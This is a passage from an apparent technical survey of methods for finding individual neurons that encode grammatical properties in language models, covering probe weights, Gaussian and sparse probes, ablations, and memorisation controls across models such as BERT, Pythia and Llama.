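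Some of that information may be about words rather than grammar. A baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag scores 91.6% on English parts of speech, only 1.9 points below the full probe. Neurons that help identify common words could therefore produce most of the 80.6%. Semantic tags are a better test because the full probe beats the baseline by 5.9 points, but the bottom neurons score well below the baseline there too.

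Across all the label sets, the average accuracy gap between classifiers retrained on the top and bottom neurons was 12.8 points for the translation models and 25.5 for the language models. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that translation models spread information across more neurons, but add that the language models, unlike the translation encoders, read in only one direction. A one-directional model with layers of the same size would also have half as many neurons, so its bottom 10% would contain fewer neurons.

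### Which labels need few neurons

To compare individual labels, Dalvi and colleagues counted the neurons that make up 25% of each label's weight mass in the translation models. Months of the year needed only a couple. The end-of-sentence mark, question adverbs such as "when", and German postpositions needed fewer than ten each. Nouns, verbs and adjectives needed several dozen, and locations were also spread across many neurons.

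The labels that needed few neurons cover small, closed sets of words. There are only twelve months, for example, and nine of them are among the ten words that most activate one neuron in the English–French model. The tenth is "presidential". Another neuron responds to "no", "not", "nothing" and "neither", and a third to numbers. Locations, by contrast, include thousands of names that have little in common in spelling or context. The number of neurons a label needs may therefore depend as much on how varied its words are as on how the network organises grammar.

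Some neurons are used for several labels. One of the top verb neurons has strongly positive activation on third-person present verbs such as "supports" and strongly negative activation on past forms such as "misappropriated", much like the tense neuron that Bau and colleagues found. Adjectives of all kinds share some neurons, while comparatives and superlatives also have their own neurons.

Finer morphological labels seem to be spread more evenly across neurons. In the German translation model, classifiers retrained on the top and bottom neurons differ by only 3.9 points on morphology, compared with 14.3 on parts of speech.

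### Pretrained transformers

Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020), in *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, applied the method to BERT, XLNet, ELMo and a transformer version of ELMo. They joined the output vectors of all layers into one vector per word. For BERT and XLNet this gives 13 × 768 = 9,984 neurons, all of them dimensions of the residual stream. They then retrained the probe on the top-ranked neurons, adding 1% at a time, until its accuracy came within about half a point of that of the probe trained on all neurons.

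| Labels | BERT | XLNet | Transformer ELMo | ELMo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 400 | 400 | 430 | 368 |
| Semantic tags | 400 | 400 | 716 | 307 |
| Phrase boundaries | 1,000 | 1,000 | 860 | 983 |
| Syntactic supertags | 1,500 | 1,500 | 2,365 | 1,014 |
| All neurons in the model | 9,984 | 9,984 | 7,168 | 3,072 |

A classifier that uses only 400 of BERT's 9,984 neurons (4%) scores 95.9% on part-of-speech tagging, against 96.0% with all of them. With ELMo, the classifier needs almost as many neurons, although ELMo has less than a third as many in total. A percentage can therefore make a property look more localised simply because the network is larger.

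Syntactic tasks need more neurons than part-of-speech tagging. The number of labels can't fully explain this, because the phrase task has only 22 labels and part-of-speech tagging has 44. Phrase boundaries depend more on neighbouring words, which may be why they need more neurons. But supertagging has 1,272 labels, so the number of labels could contribute there.

Finding these small sets of neurons doesn't show that the property is located in them. In *Discovering Salient Neurons in deep NLP models*, Durrani, Dalvi and Sajjad (2023) added another transformer (RoBERTa) and retrained probes on equally large sets of random and bottom-ranked neurons.

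| Model and labels | All neurons | Top | Random | Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, part of speech (5% kept) | 96.2 | 95.9 | 94.1 | 93.2 |
| XLNet, part of speech (5% kept) | 96.2 | 96.5 | 95.2 | 91.2 |
| BERT, phrase boundaries (10% kept) | 95.1 | 95.0 | 92.6 | 91.6 |

Almost any 500 of BERT's neurons are enough to predict parts of speech nearly as well as the whole network. In a multilingual version of BERT, the ranking made almost no difference for English, with accuracy of 94.60% for the top neurons, 94.55% for random ones and 94.48% for the bottom ones. The ranking again mattered much more in the masking test, where keeping the top 20% of BERT's neurons gave 90% accuracy on parts of speech, compared with 28% for a random 20% and 17% for the bottom 20%.

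That gap is partly a product of the tuning. The transformer studies choose $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ by an automatic search for the highest value of

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_t - A_b) - \tfrac{1}{2}(A_z - A_l),$$

where $A_t$ and $A_b$ are the probe's accuracies with only the top or bottom 20% of neurons kept, $A_z$ is its accuracy without penalties and $A_l$ its accuracy with them. The search therefore favours penalties that separate the top neurons from the bottom ones.

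Some of the retrained accuracy also comes from memorisation. To measure this, Durrani and colleagues in 2020 gave each word a random but fixed label and trained probes to predict it. Subtracting their reported differences from the part-of-speech scores gives an accuracy on the random labels of about 82% with all of BERT's neurons and 64% with the top 400. A probe can memorise fewer words with the smaller set, but still a good deal.

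Later training can make the information much less redundant. In the 2023 study, Durrani and colleagues fine-tuned the models on several language-understanding tasks and repeated the analysis. After XLNet had learned to judge whether a sentence answers a question, its bottom 5% of neurons gave only 10% accuracy on parts of speech, down from 91%, while the top 5% still gave 95%. BERT's bottom neurons hardly changed. This suggests that how widely a property is distributed depends on the model and its training as well as on the property. Alternatively, fine-tuning may have left the activations of XLNet's bottom neurons varying too little for a new probe to learn from them in ten passes through the data.

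### Layers and differences between models

In both transformer studies, the top neurons for parts of speech are mainly in lower layers and those for supertags in higher ones. Neurons for word endings are concentrated in the first two layers, where the network may be reassembling words that its tokeniser has split. In BERT, however, the top neurons for every task are spread across most layers.

XLNet's neurons are also more specialised than BERT's. XLNet needs about as many neurons as BERT for parts of speech overall, but fewer for each label, because fewer of its neurons serve several labels at once. The number of neurons varies by label, much as in the translation models. Determiners and numbers take as few as ten, while nouns and verbs take many more.

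Durrani and colleagues argued in 2020 that one probe trained on all layers locates a property more precisely than a separate probe on each. In the transformer version of ELMo, separate probes on layers 1, 2 and 3 predict parts of speech almost equally well, but most of the joint probe's top neurons are in layer 1. This concentration may come from the lasso penalty, which tends to give the weight to one of several correlated neurons, because neighbouring layers of the residual stream carry much the same information. If so, the separate probes may better show where the information is available.

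### When neurons are correlated or differ in scale

A neuron can get a large weight without encoding the property. Suppose neuron A's activation is a tense signal plus the word's position in the sentence, and neuron B's activation is the position alone. The probe can recover tense exactly by subtracting B from A, which gives the two neurons weights of equal size. A and B then tie in the ranking, although B is unrelated to tense.

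Informative neurons can rank too low when they have copies. If four neurons are identical, ridge gives each a quarter of the weight that one would get alone, and a less informative neuron without copies can outrank all four. Lasso may give one the full weight and put the other three at the bottom. This could be one reason bottom-ranked neurons do so well after retraining.

The scale of a neuron's activations also distorts the ranking. A neuron with activations of ±1 needs a weight of 2 to move a score by 2, while one with activations of ±0.1 carries the same information but needs a weight of 20. Without penalties, the second neuron therefore ranks far higher. A ridge penalty is proportional to the squared weight, which is 400 for the second neuron and 4 for the first, so the probe gives most of the weight to the first. The ranking can thus favour either neuron, depending on $\lambda_1$ and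 $\lambda_2$.

Sajjad and colleagues note that the variance of neurons differs strikingly between layers, and recommend z-normalisation, which subtracts each neuron's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Durrani and colleagues' 2023 algorithm has no such step, so part of the pattern across layers may reflect the size of the activations.

The choice of penalty affects how much a ranking agrees with those from other methods. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) compared the top neurons that six methods chose for parts of speech in BERT. Overlap was the number of neurons on both of two lists divided by the number on either. The elastic-net ranking had an average overlap of 0.26 with the other methods, lasso 0.24 and ridge 0.18, compared with 0.02 for random lists. The paper also found that last-layer neurons are highly correlated and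 the hardest to interpret. Weights are therefore least reliable in the layers where the transformer studies found many of the neurons for syntax.

Ranking each neuron separately, by the difference between its average activations on words with and without the label, avoids the problem of A and B, but it can fill the list with neurons that behave almost identically. When Durrani and colleagues used this ranking for phrase boundaries in BERT in 2023, a probe retrained on the top 10% of neurons scored 90.4%, less than the 92.6% from random neurons. A random set is more varied, which probably helps a new probe more than many neurons with the same strong signal. The Gaussian probe accounts for this overlap by adding neurons one at a time according to how much each improves the prediction.

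### Ranking by effect on the next word

Even reliable probe weights don't show which neurons the model uses. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025) instead ranked neurons by their influence on the model's prediction. They gave Llama 3 8B unfinished sentences and studied whether its next word was a noun, verb, adjective or adverb, whereas the earlier studies predicted the label of the current word.

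Llama's feed-forward block computes two vectors from the residual stream, passes one through a nonlinearity, and multiplies the two element by element. The study ranked the elements of the vector that doesn't go through the nonlinearity, before the multiplication, so a neuron here is one factor of an MLP neuron's activation. Each of the 32 layers has 14,336 of these neurons, for a total of 458,752.

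The score comes from a method called integrated gradients. If $\bar f$ is the neuron's actual activation and $P$ the probability that the next word belongs to the category in question, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{\bar f}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial P\big(\tfrac{k}{m}\bar f\big)}{\partial f}, \qquad m = 10.$$

This method raises the activation from zero to its actual value in ten steps, averages how steeply the probability changes at each step, and multiplies the average by the activation. For each sentence, Saki Norouzi and colleagues kept the top 5% of neurons in every layer. For each category, they then took the 100 neurons per layer that were in the top 5% most often. They used a chi-squared test to remove neurons that appeared in each category about as often as the category's frequency would predict. This left 5,228 neurons, 1.1% of the total.

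On new sentences, a classifier predicted the category of the next word with an average accuracy of 84% across layers, rising from 73% in the first five layers to 92% in the last five. Always answering "noun" would score about 42%. However, the classifier's inputs recorded which of the selected neurons had high scores for that sentence. Those scores come from the model's prediction, so the inputs already contain information about the answer. The result therefore doesn't show that the raw activations encode the category, and it isn't comparable with the probe accuracies above.

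The ablation is more informative. Disabling the 5,228 neurons changed the category of the predicted word in 41.2% of cases on average, while disabling the same number of random neurons in each layer changed it in 3.6%. Adjectives changed most often (59.2%) and nouns least (22.3%). The selected neurons clearly matter to the output, but the random neurons are a weak control, because Saki Norouzi and colleagues had chosen the selected neurons for their large influence. Disabling any equally influential set might change the predicted word, and often its category too. The neurons that the chi-squared test removed would be a fairer control, since they also have high scores but no clear preference for one category.

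## Searching for the smallest set of neurons that predicts a property

A neuron's weight in a probe depends on the scale of its activations, the penalties used in training and how many other neurons carry the same information. A more direct method is to pick a set of neurons, train a probe on them alone and measure how well it predicts the property. The size of the smallest set that predicts nearly as well as the whole vector is an estimate of how localised the property is.

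Torroba Hennigen, Williams and Cotterell (2020), in *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection*, state this as an optimisation problem. Let $D$ be all the neurons in a vector, $h^{(n)}$ the activations at word $n$, and $v^{(n)}$ the correct value of the property, such as "past". For a subset $C$ of the neurons, $h_C$ contains only their activations. The best set of at most $k$ neurons is

$$C^\star = \underset{C \subseteq D,\; |C| \le k}{\operatorname{argmax}} \; \sum_{n=1}^{N} \log p_{\theta_C}\big(v^{(n)} \mid h_C^{(n)}\big),$$

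where $p_{\theta_C}$ is the probability that a probe trained on the neurons in $C$ assigns to the correct value. The sum runs over held-out words.

Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a real model. The output of multilingual BERT has 768 neurons, and there are about $10^{79}$ ways to choose 50 of them. A greedy search takes far less computation. It tries every neuron alone, keeps the best, tries each of the other 767 together with it, keeps the best pair, and so on. But reaching 50 neurons still requires training 768 + 767 + … + 719 = 37,175 probes for each property in each language. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues use the simpler count of 50 × 768 = 38,400.

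### One Gaussian for each value of the property

Their solution is a probe that they train once on all the neurons and can then apply to any subset. It models the activations instead of modelling the label directly. For each value $v$ of the property, they fit a multivariate Gaussian, which consists of a mean activation for every neuron ($\mu_v$) and a covariance matrix ($\Sigma_v$) that records how much each neuron varies and how the neurons vary together:

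$$\mathcal{N}(h \mid \mu_v, \Sigma_v) = |2\pi\Sigma_v|^{-\frac12}\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12 (h-\mu_v)^\top \Sigma_v^{-1} (h-\mu_v)\Big).$$

Bayes' rule turns these densities into a prediction, with $p(v)$ as the overall frequency of the value:

$$p(v \mid h_C) = \frac{p(v)\,\mathcal{N}(h_C \mid \mu_{v,C}, \Sigma_{v,C})}{\sum_{v'} p(v')\,\mathcal{N}(h_C \mid \mu_{v',C}, \Sigma_{v',C})}.$$

Removing a neuron from the Gaussian only requires deleting its entry from the mean and its row and column from the covariance matrix. The result is exactly the Gaussian that describes the other neurons, so the greedy search needs no retraining.

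Take neurons A and B from the previous section again, where A combines tense with position and B tracks position alone, and add a little noise to A. With invented numbers and equally common past and present verbs, the fitted Gaussians are

$$\mu_{\text{past}} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \quad \mu_{\text{present}} = \begin{pmatrix}-1\\0\end{pmatrix}, \quad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1.25 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix} \text{ for both.}$$

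Without B, the probe has only A, which has a mean of 1 for past tense and −1 for present, with a variance of 1.25. This probe is right 81% of the time. B has the same distribution for both tenses, so a probe on B alone performs at chance. With both neurons, the log-odds of past tense are $8(A - B)$, and accuracy rises to 98%. For a verb with $A = 0.5$ and $B = 1.5$, the probe on A alone gives a 69% probability of past tense. The probe on both neurons gives a 99.97% probability of present tense, because A is high only because of the verb's late position.

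Dimension selection can therefore still pick a neuron like B, which helps only by canceling noise in another neuron. The greedy search can also miss a good pair. If position varied ten times as much in this example, A alone would be right only 54% of the time, but A and B together would still be right 98% of the time. The search would start with any neuron that did better than A alone.

The two best neurons of multilingual BERT largely separate English present and past tense. Fitting the full model is harder because each Gaussian over all 768 neurons has 296,064 parameters. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues add a weak prior that keeps the covariance matrix usable when there are fewer words than neurons, but a probe this large can still memorise words.

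### Scoring a set of neurons in bits

Accuracy can be misleading when one value is much more common than the others. On Latin, the Gaussian probe averaged just over 65% across properties, which sounds respectable until one learns that always guessing the most common value scores 65%. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues therefore prefer mutual information, the amount by which seeing the activations reduces uncertainty about the property. They divide it by the initial uncertainty, the entropy $H(V) = -\sum_v p(v)\log_2 p(v)$, to make properties comparable:

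$$\text{NMI}(C) = 1 - \frac{-\frac1N \sum_{n} \log_2 p\big(v^{(n)} \mid h_C^{(n)}\big)}{H(V)}.$$

A score of 1 means the probe is always certain and right, and 0 means it predicts no better than the overall frequencies would. If two tenses are equally common, a probe that always gives the correct one a probability of 90% scores 0.85. The score can also be negative. A probe that is 99% sure of every answer but wrong about one verb in five scores −0.34, despite an accuracy of 80%.

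The score is a lower bound on the information in the neurons, because a better probe might extract more. Adding a neuron can't lower the true mutual information, so if the estimate falls as the set grows, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues report the highest estimate up to that point.

### Thirty-six languages

They applied the method to treebanks in 36 languages, covering properties such as number, gender, case, tense and aspect. They used two sets of word vectors. One came from the final layer of multilingual BERT, so its neurons are dimensions of the residual stream. The other came from fastText, an older system that gives each word the same vector of 300 numbers in every context.

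On average, about 35 neurons in BERT and about 10 in fastText were enough to predict a property, and adding more improved accuracy little. With only two neurons, fastText scored 0.306, about twice BERT's score. With 50, the gap shrank to 0.053, and BERT was ahead for number, gender and animacy. For both, accuracy with 50 neurons was about as high as with all of them.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues conclude that grammatical information is more concentrated in fastText than in BERT. The difference is smaller as a share of each vector, at 3.3% of fastText's neurons and 4.6% of BERT's. As with the sets that Durrani and colleagues found, the remaining neurons may still carry the information even though a small set is enough for prediction.

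The figure of 35 also depends on how well a Gaussian describes the activations. A Gaussian's density falls so quickly away from the mean that unusual values make the probe far too confident. Suppose a neuron averages 0 for both tenses, with a standard deviation of 1 on present verbs and 1.2 on past verbs, but occasionally reaches 10 on verbs of either tense. At 10, the density of the past-tense Gaussian is 3.6 million times that of the present-tense one. A present verb with that activation adds about 22 bits to the probe's loss, which cancels the gain from some 20 verbs that it gets right with certainty. Elhage and colleagues found that extreme values like this are common in the residual stream.

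Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and show estimates that begin to fall as the search adds neurons. The levelling-off at 35 may therefore be due partly to the probe rather than BERT. The search can also overlook useful neurons. The Gaussian probe missed two fastText neurons that are informative about number in Portuguese, and they were found only with a model that mixes the Gaussian with a heavier-tailed distribution.

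### A probe trained on changing subsets

A linear probe makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it works badly when most of its inputs are set to zero after training, as the masking tests of Dalvi and colleagues showed. Stańczak, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022), in *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing*, solve this by setting neurons to zero during training. At each step they draw five subsets of neurons, set the neurons outside each subset to zero, and adjust the weights to improve predictions from those that remain. The resulting probe has one set of weights that should work for any subset.

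Formally, the subset $C$ is a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that the probe averages over:

$$p_\theta(v \mid h) = \sum_{C \subseteq D} p_\theta(v \mid C, h)\, p(C).$$

The sum has $2^{768}$ terms, so Stańczak and colleagues approximate it with a second distribution over subsets, $q_\phi(C)$, which they train along with the probe. They maximise

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{C \sim q_\phi}\big[\log p_\theta(v^{(n)}, C \mid h^{(n)})\big] + H(q_\phi)\Big),$$

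which can never exceed the logarithm of the true likelihood. The first term makes $q_\phi$ favour subsets that predict the property well. The second, the entropy of $q_\phi$, rewards it for continuing to cover many different subsets.

They tried two forms of $q_\phi$, each with a weight $w_d$ for every neuron. Poisson sampling includes neuron $d$ with probability $w_d/(1+w_d)$, independently of the others. If all the weights were 1, nearly every subset would contain between about 340 and 430 neurons, so the probe would rarely train on a small one. Conditional Poisson sampling first draws a size uniformly at random, then draws a subset of that size. The ordinary linear probe is the special case in which every subset contains all the neurons.

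The test covered 29 language-property pairs across six languages and again used the final layer of multilingual BERT. For each subset size, Stańczak and colleagues drew 100 random subsets and compared the probes' normalised mutual information. The table shows how often the conditional Poisson version beat the two earlier probes, followed by the average scores.

| Neurons in subset | Beat Gaussian | Beat linear | Conditional Poisson score | Gaussian score | Linear score |
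|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 99% | 0.04 | −0.15 | −0.28 |
| 50 | 58% | 100% | 0.18 | −1.20 | −0.18 |
| 100 | 70% | 100% | 0.31 | −3.97 | −0.06 |
| 250 | 99% | 100% | 0.54 | −61.70 | 0.24 |
| 500 | 100% | 98% | 0.69 | −413.80 | 0.59 |

The Gaussian probe's very poor averages come from a few extreme failures, since it still had the better score in 42% of cases at 50 neurons. It also tended to be more accurate than the new probes, so the main problem is the confidence of its predictions. When neurons were chosen by greedy search rather than at random, the Gaussian probe was slightly ahead for the smallest sets and far behind for larger ones. It is therefore still a reasonable choice for finding the best handful of neurons, but a poor one for measuring how much information a hundred neurons contain.

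Sharing one set of weights between all subsets also worsens the results. For six of the properties, Stańczak and colleagues trained a new linear probe on every random subset. These probes averaged 0.36 with 50 neurons, compared with 0.21 for the conditional Poisson probe on the same properties. But retraining takes hours instead of minutes for a property like English number.

The retrained probes are also some of the best evidence on how BERT distributes grammatical information. They averaged 0.10 with ten random neurons, 0.36 with 50, 0.70 with 250 and 0.81 with all 768, so a random third of the neurons gives most of the full score. The best two BERT neurons in the 36-language study scored about 0.15, more than ten random ones do here, although the languages and properties differ. Some neurons are much more informative than others, but much of the information lies outside the best few.

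How concentrated the information is may also vary by language. As the probe uses more neurons, its score for gender rises more slowly in Russian and Polish than in Arabic and Portuguese. Stańczak and colleagues take this to mean that gender information is more dispersed in Russian and Polish. But these two languages have three genders, while Arabic and Portuguese have two, so the probe may need more neurons simply because the task is harder.

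### Probes limited to k neurons

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues moved the search to MLP neurons, which have a privileged basis, and to models that generate text. They used seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and 12,288 to 524,288 MLP neurons. Their k-sparse probe is a linear classifier with non-zero weights on at most $k$ neurons. With $k = 1$, it finds the best single neuron, and raising $k$ shows how much adding others improves the prediction.

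They converted every property into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a token is a plural noun. Their linguistic labels came from an English treebank and covered 16 parts of speech, 29 grammatical relations and 22 morphological features. The choice of negative examples matters because a probe could distinguish past-tense verbs from random words fairly well using a neuron that responds to all verbs. For tense, they therefore used other verbs as the negative examples.

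To reduce the computation needed, Gurnee and colleagues kept only the 1,024 neurons in each layer with the largest difference in average activation between positive and negative examples. They then trained a probe on these neurons, dropped those with the smallest weights, retrained, and repeated until one neuron was left. For small $k$, they also tried an algorithm that can find a provably optimal set, although it often reached its one-minute limit on a shortlist of 50 neurons.

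The simplest method was almost as good. The table gives the F1 score in the best layer, averaged over models and properties, including non-linguistic properties.

| How the neurons were chosen | 1 neuron | 8 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in average activation | 0.832 | 0.890 |
| Algorithm with optimality proof | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| Random | 0.573 | 0.755 |

For phrase boundaries in BERT, choosing neurons by the difference in averages did worse than choosing them at random, but Durrani and colleagues kept a tenth of all neurons in that test. With eight or fewer, overlap between similar neurons does little harm. The small gain from one neuron to eight also suggests that many of these properties each have a single neuron that predicts them fairly well.

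### Dedicated neurons and combinations

The clearest dedicated neurons respond to the language of a text. One neuron in the 70-million-parameter model is active on French and almost nothing else. Ablating it raised the model's prediction loss on French text by 8% on average and barely affected other languages. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, ablating a French neuron that was just as specific raised the loss by only 0.2%.

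Grammatical neurons match their labels less closely. In the largest model, one neuron in layer 8 is active on every passive verb, but also on neighbouring prepositions and on some past participles that modify nouns. A neuron in layer 9 responds to most verbs, especially infinitives, but not to passive ones. The first therefore has high recall but low precision for passive verbs, while the second has high precision but low recall for verbs in general. Both match treebank categories imperfectly, but they may perfectly match categories that linguists don't use.

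Other neurons respond to punctuation at the end of a sentence. Their output vectors raise the probability of most capitalised words, such as "However", and reduce it for most lower-case words. These effects suggest what the neurons do in the model, which probe scores alone can't show.

Detecting compound words such as "social security" in ordinary text required combinations of neurons. Gurnee and colleagues tested 21 compound words, using negative examples that contained only one of the two words. Many individual neurons separated these examples almost perfectly, but in ordinary text the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. Adding up the activations of three such neurons singled out "social security" almost perfectly, because they had few other phrases in common. This way of representing phrases with overlapping sets of neurons is called superposition, and it seems to be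 most common in early layers.

A probe on a whole layer recognised prefixes and suffixes fairly accurately, but no small set of neurons did. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model doesn't need dedicated neurons for them because the vector for the token itself already contains this information.

Larger models were sparser on average, but this was mainly true of programming languages and facts about people. Parts of speech needed about as many neurons in small models as in large ones. One explanation is that even the smallest Pythia model learns these categories. In other cases, a larger model may replace one general neuron with several specialised ones. The best single neuron then predicts the general category less well, so the property looks more distributed.

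A probe that needs several neurons doesn't show that the property is in superposition, because each neuron might have a clear meaning of its own. A noun probe, for example, might combine one neuron for people's names with another for place names. Sparse probing also examines only one layer at a time, and it tends to leave out neurons that duplicate those already selected because they add nothing to the prediction.

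### Newer models

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, used sparse probes to compare MLP neurons with transcoder features in eight models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. A transcoder is a network trained to reproduce an MLP block's output using a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. The 113 classification tasks came from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) and cover topics such as sentiment, facts and programming languages rather than grammar. They measured each probe's AUC, the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one.

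In Llama 3.1 8B, the best single neuron averaged 0.883, compared with 0.843 for the best transcoder feature. Sets of 16 averaged 0.925 for neurons and 0.911 for transcoder features. Neurons scored higher in every model and at every set size tested. This is surprising, because people build transcoders largely to get cleaner units than neurons.

Word pairs were the exception. On 1,500 pairs such as "public health", the best single neuron in each of the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B had a high average score, between 0.85 and 0.89. But Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the text activating each chosen neuron most strongly almost never contained the right pair, compared with 75.6% of the time for transcoder features. The neurons scored well without representing the pair specifically, as with the compound words in Pythia. In Gemma 4 26B, which has about nine times as many MLP neurons per layer,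 the text contained the right pair in 20.1% of cases. Having more neurons may therefore allow individual neurons to be more specialised.

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked instead for small sets of neurons that a model needs for its own predictions. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts and estimated each MLP neuron's influence on the predicted next token. They grouped neurons that were repeatedly influential on the same prompts, so they didn't have to choose a property in advance, and a group could span many layers.

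One group of six neurons, spread across six layers, makes the model more likely to predict words beginning with a vowel after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the model normally predicts "essential", but with these neurons set to zero it predicts "crucial". Shilov and colleagues measured such changes by KL divergence, which is 0 when the next-token probabilities stay the same. On 8,000 random prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons gave a median of 4.99, while removing six random ones changed most predictions very little. They then removed all of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers except the six and four others that rank among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts, which gave a median of only 0.053.

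Most of the six neurons are partly interchangeable. Removing any one does almost no damage, but removing several does a lot. A search for a single neuron behind this rule would probably have found no neuron that mattered, even though the rule depends on very few.

The method also found nine neurons that detect the plural ending "-s" and eight that detect the adverb ending "-ly". This may not contradict the negative result for suffixes in Pythia, because the models and tests differ. A model can need certain neurons to use an ending when predicting the next word, even if those neurons aren't the best predictors of whether the ending is present.

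Small groups like these account for only part of what the model does. On 10.3% of new prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons could replace the full set of MLP neurons in at least one layer, and on 3.3% it could do so in at least twelve layers. For the remaining prompts, either the model uses more neurons or the search missed the right group.

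## Testing whether a ranking of neurons is sound

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues used the same Gaussian probe to choose neurons and to score them. Dalvi and colleagues ranked neurons by the weights of a linear probe and tested the ranking with another linear probe. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) argue that such tests mix up the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe. Badly chosen neurons can still score well if the probe is strong, and even the best can score badly if it is weak. To separate the two, Antverg and Belinkov tested each probe on rankings from other methods and added a ranking that needs no probe.

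### Probeless: ranking by differences in averages

For each value $z$ of a property, such as feminine for gender, let $q(z)$ be the vector of average activations over all words with that value. The new method, Probeless, scores every neuron by

$$r = \sum_{z,\,z'} |q(z) - q(z')|,$$

where the subtraction and the absolute value apply to each neuron separately. The neuron with the highest score comes first. For a property with two values, this is the difference in average activation that Gurnee and colleagues used for their shortlists.

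This example uses three invented neurons and a language with three genders. The scores count each pair of genders once, although the formula counts each pair in both orders, which would double every score without changing the ranking.

| Neuron | Masculine average | Feminine average | Neuter average | Score | Standard deviation within a gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| n1 | 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.8 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.6 | 0.2 |
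| n2 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 3.0 | 4.0 |
| n3 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 0.1 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.2 | 0.1 |

Probeless ranks n2 first. But if the activations follow a bell curve, a threshold on n1 correctly classifies words as masculine or feminine 98% of the time, and a threshold on n2 only 55% of the time. The average activations for masculine and feminine words are further apart in n2 only because its activations vary so much. Probeless is very fast because it only averages and sorts, but it doesn't correct for scale.

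### Fourteen pairings of probe and ranking

Antverg and Belinkov took word vectors from layers 2, 7 and 12 of multilingual BERT, so the neurons are dimensions of the residual stream. They tested 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, covering nine languages and 13 attributes such as tense, gender and case. For each combination, they computed the Gaussian ranking, the Probeless ranking, and a ranking by average absolute weight in a linear probe. They added the reverse of each ranking and one random order, for seven in total. They then trained a linear and a Gaussian probe on the top neurons from each ranking, using up to 150.

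In almost half of the combinations, all three rankings beat the random order, which beat all three reversed rankings, as one would hope. In the others, the choice of probe could matter more than the choice of neurons. For most part-of-speech combinations, once the sets of neurons were large enough, the Gaussian probe with a random or even a reversed ranking was more accurate than the linear probe with its own best ranking. Elsewhere, as with Russian animacy in layer 2 of XLM-R, another multilingual model, the Gaussian probe did so badly that the linear probe beat it even when the linear probe used a random or reversed ranking. The Gaussian probe was sometimes less accurate than always guessing the most common value, because few of the informative neurons had bell-shaped activations.

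Comparing rankings under the same probe avoids this problem. Each probe did significantly better with a ranking than with a random order, and better with a random order than with a reversed ranking, so all three methods tend to put informative neurons near the top. For small sets of neurons, the linear probe was more accurate with the Gaussian ranking than with its own. For larger sets, its own ranking was better, probably because the greedy Gaussian search misses some informative neurons. The Probeless ranking usually did worse than both.

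The three rankings also shared more neurons than expected by chance. Two random lists of 100 neurons out of 768 share 13 on average, and three random lists share 1.7. The three methods' top-100 lists shared more than 1.7 neurons in every combination.

### How memorising words inflates accuracy

A probe can label words correctly without using grammatical information, by identifying each word and assigning its usual label. Dalvi and colleagues measured how well this works for English parts of speech with a baseline that gives each word its most frequent tag.

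Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how much a probe memorises with a control task, the test that Durrani and colleagues later ran on BERT. Every word type (a distinct word, however often it occurs) has a random but fixed label. "Ministers" might always be a preposition and "held" always a number, so a probe can only learn the labels word by word. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

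$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real labels} - \text{accuracy on the control labels}.$$

For English parts of speech in the first layer of ELMo, three probes had almost the same accuracy but very different selectivity.

| Probe | Real labels | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

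Antverg and Belinkov found that, beyond a certain number of neurons, the linear probe was more selective than the Gaussian one with every ranking. Memorisation therefore explains part of the Gaussian probe's lead. They had dropped labels that covered fewer than 100 word types to make memorising harder, but the part-of-speech data still included many words from small closed classes, such as pronouns and determiners.

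Low selectivity can result from the vectors as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the language model itself to do the tagging. It scored 74.5% on the control labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones, which made it look like the least selective probe when other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that the vectors contain no information that helps with a random task. If a word is easy to identify from its vector, the control task is easy for any probe. Hewitt and Liang's results fit this explanation. Probes on ELMo's second layer were slightly less accurate than those on the first (96.6% against 97.2%) but more selective (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because words are easier to identify from the first layer. Selectivity is therefore most useful for comparing probes on the same vectors.

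A control also has to account for the shortcut a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to predict which hidden states, when patched into the model, lead it to the right answer. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore used one control that gave all states at a position the same random label and another that shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes outperformed the second control. Tests of neurons for subjects and objects need the same kind of control, since position alone partly predicts those labels.

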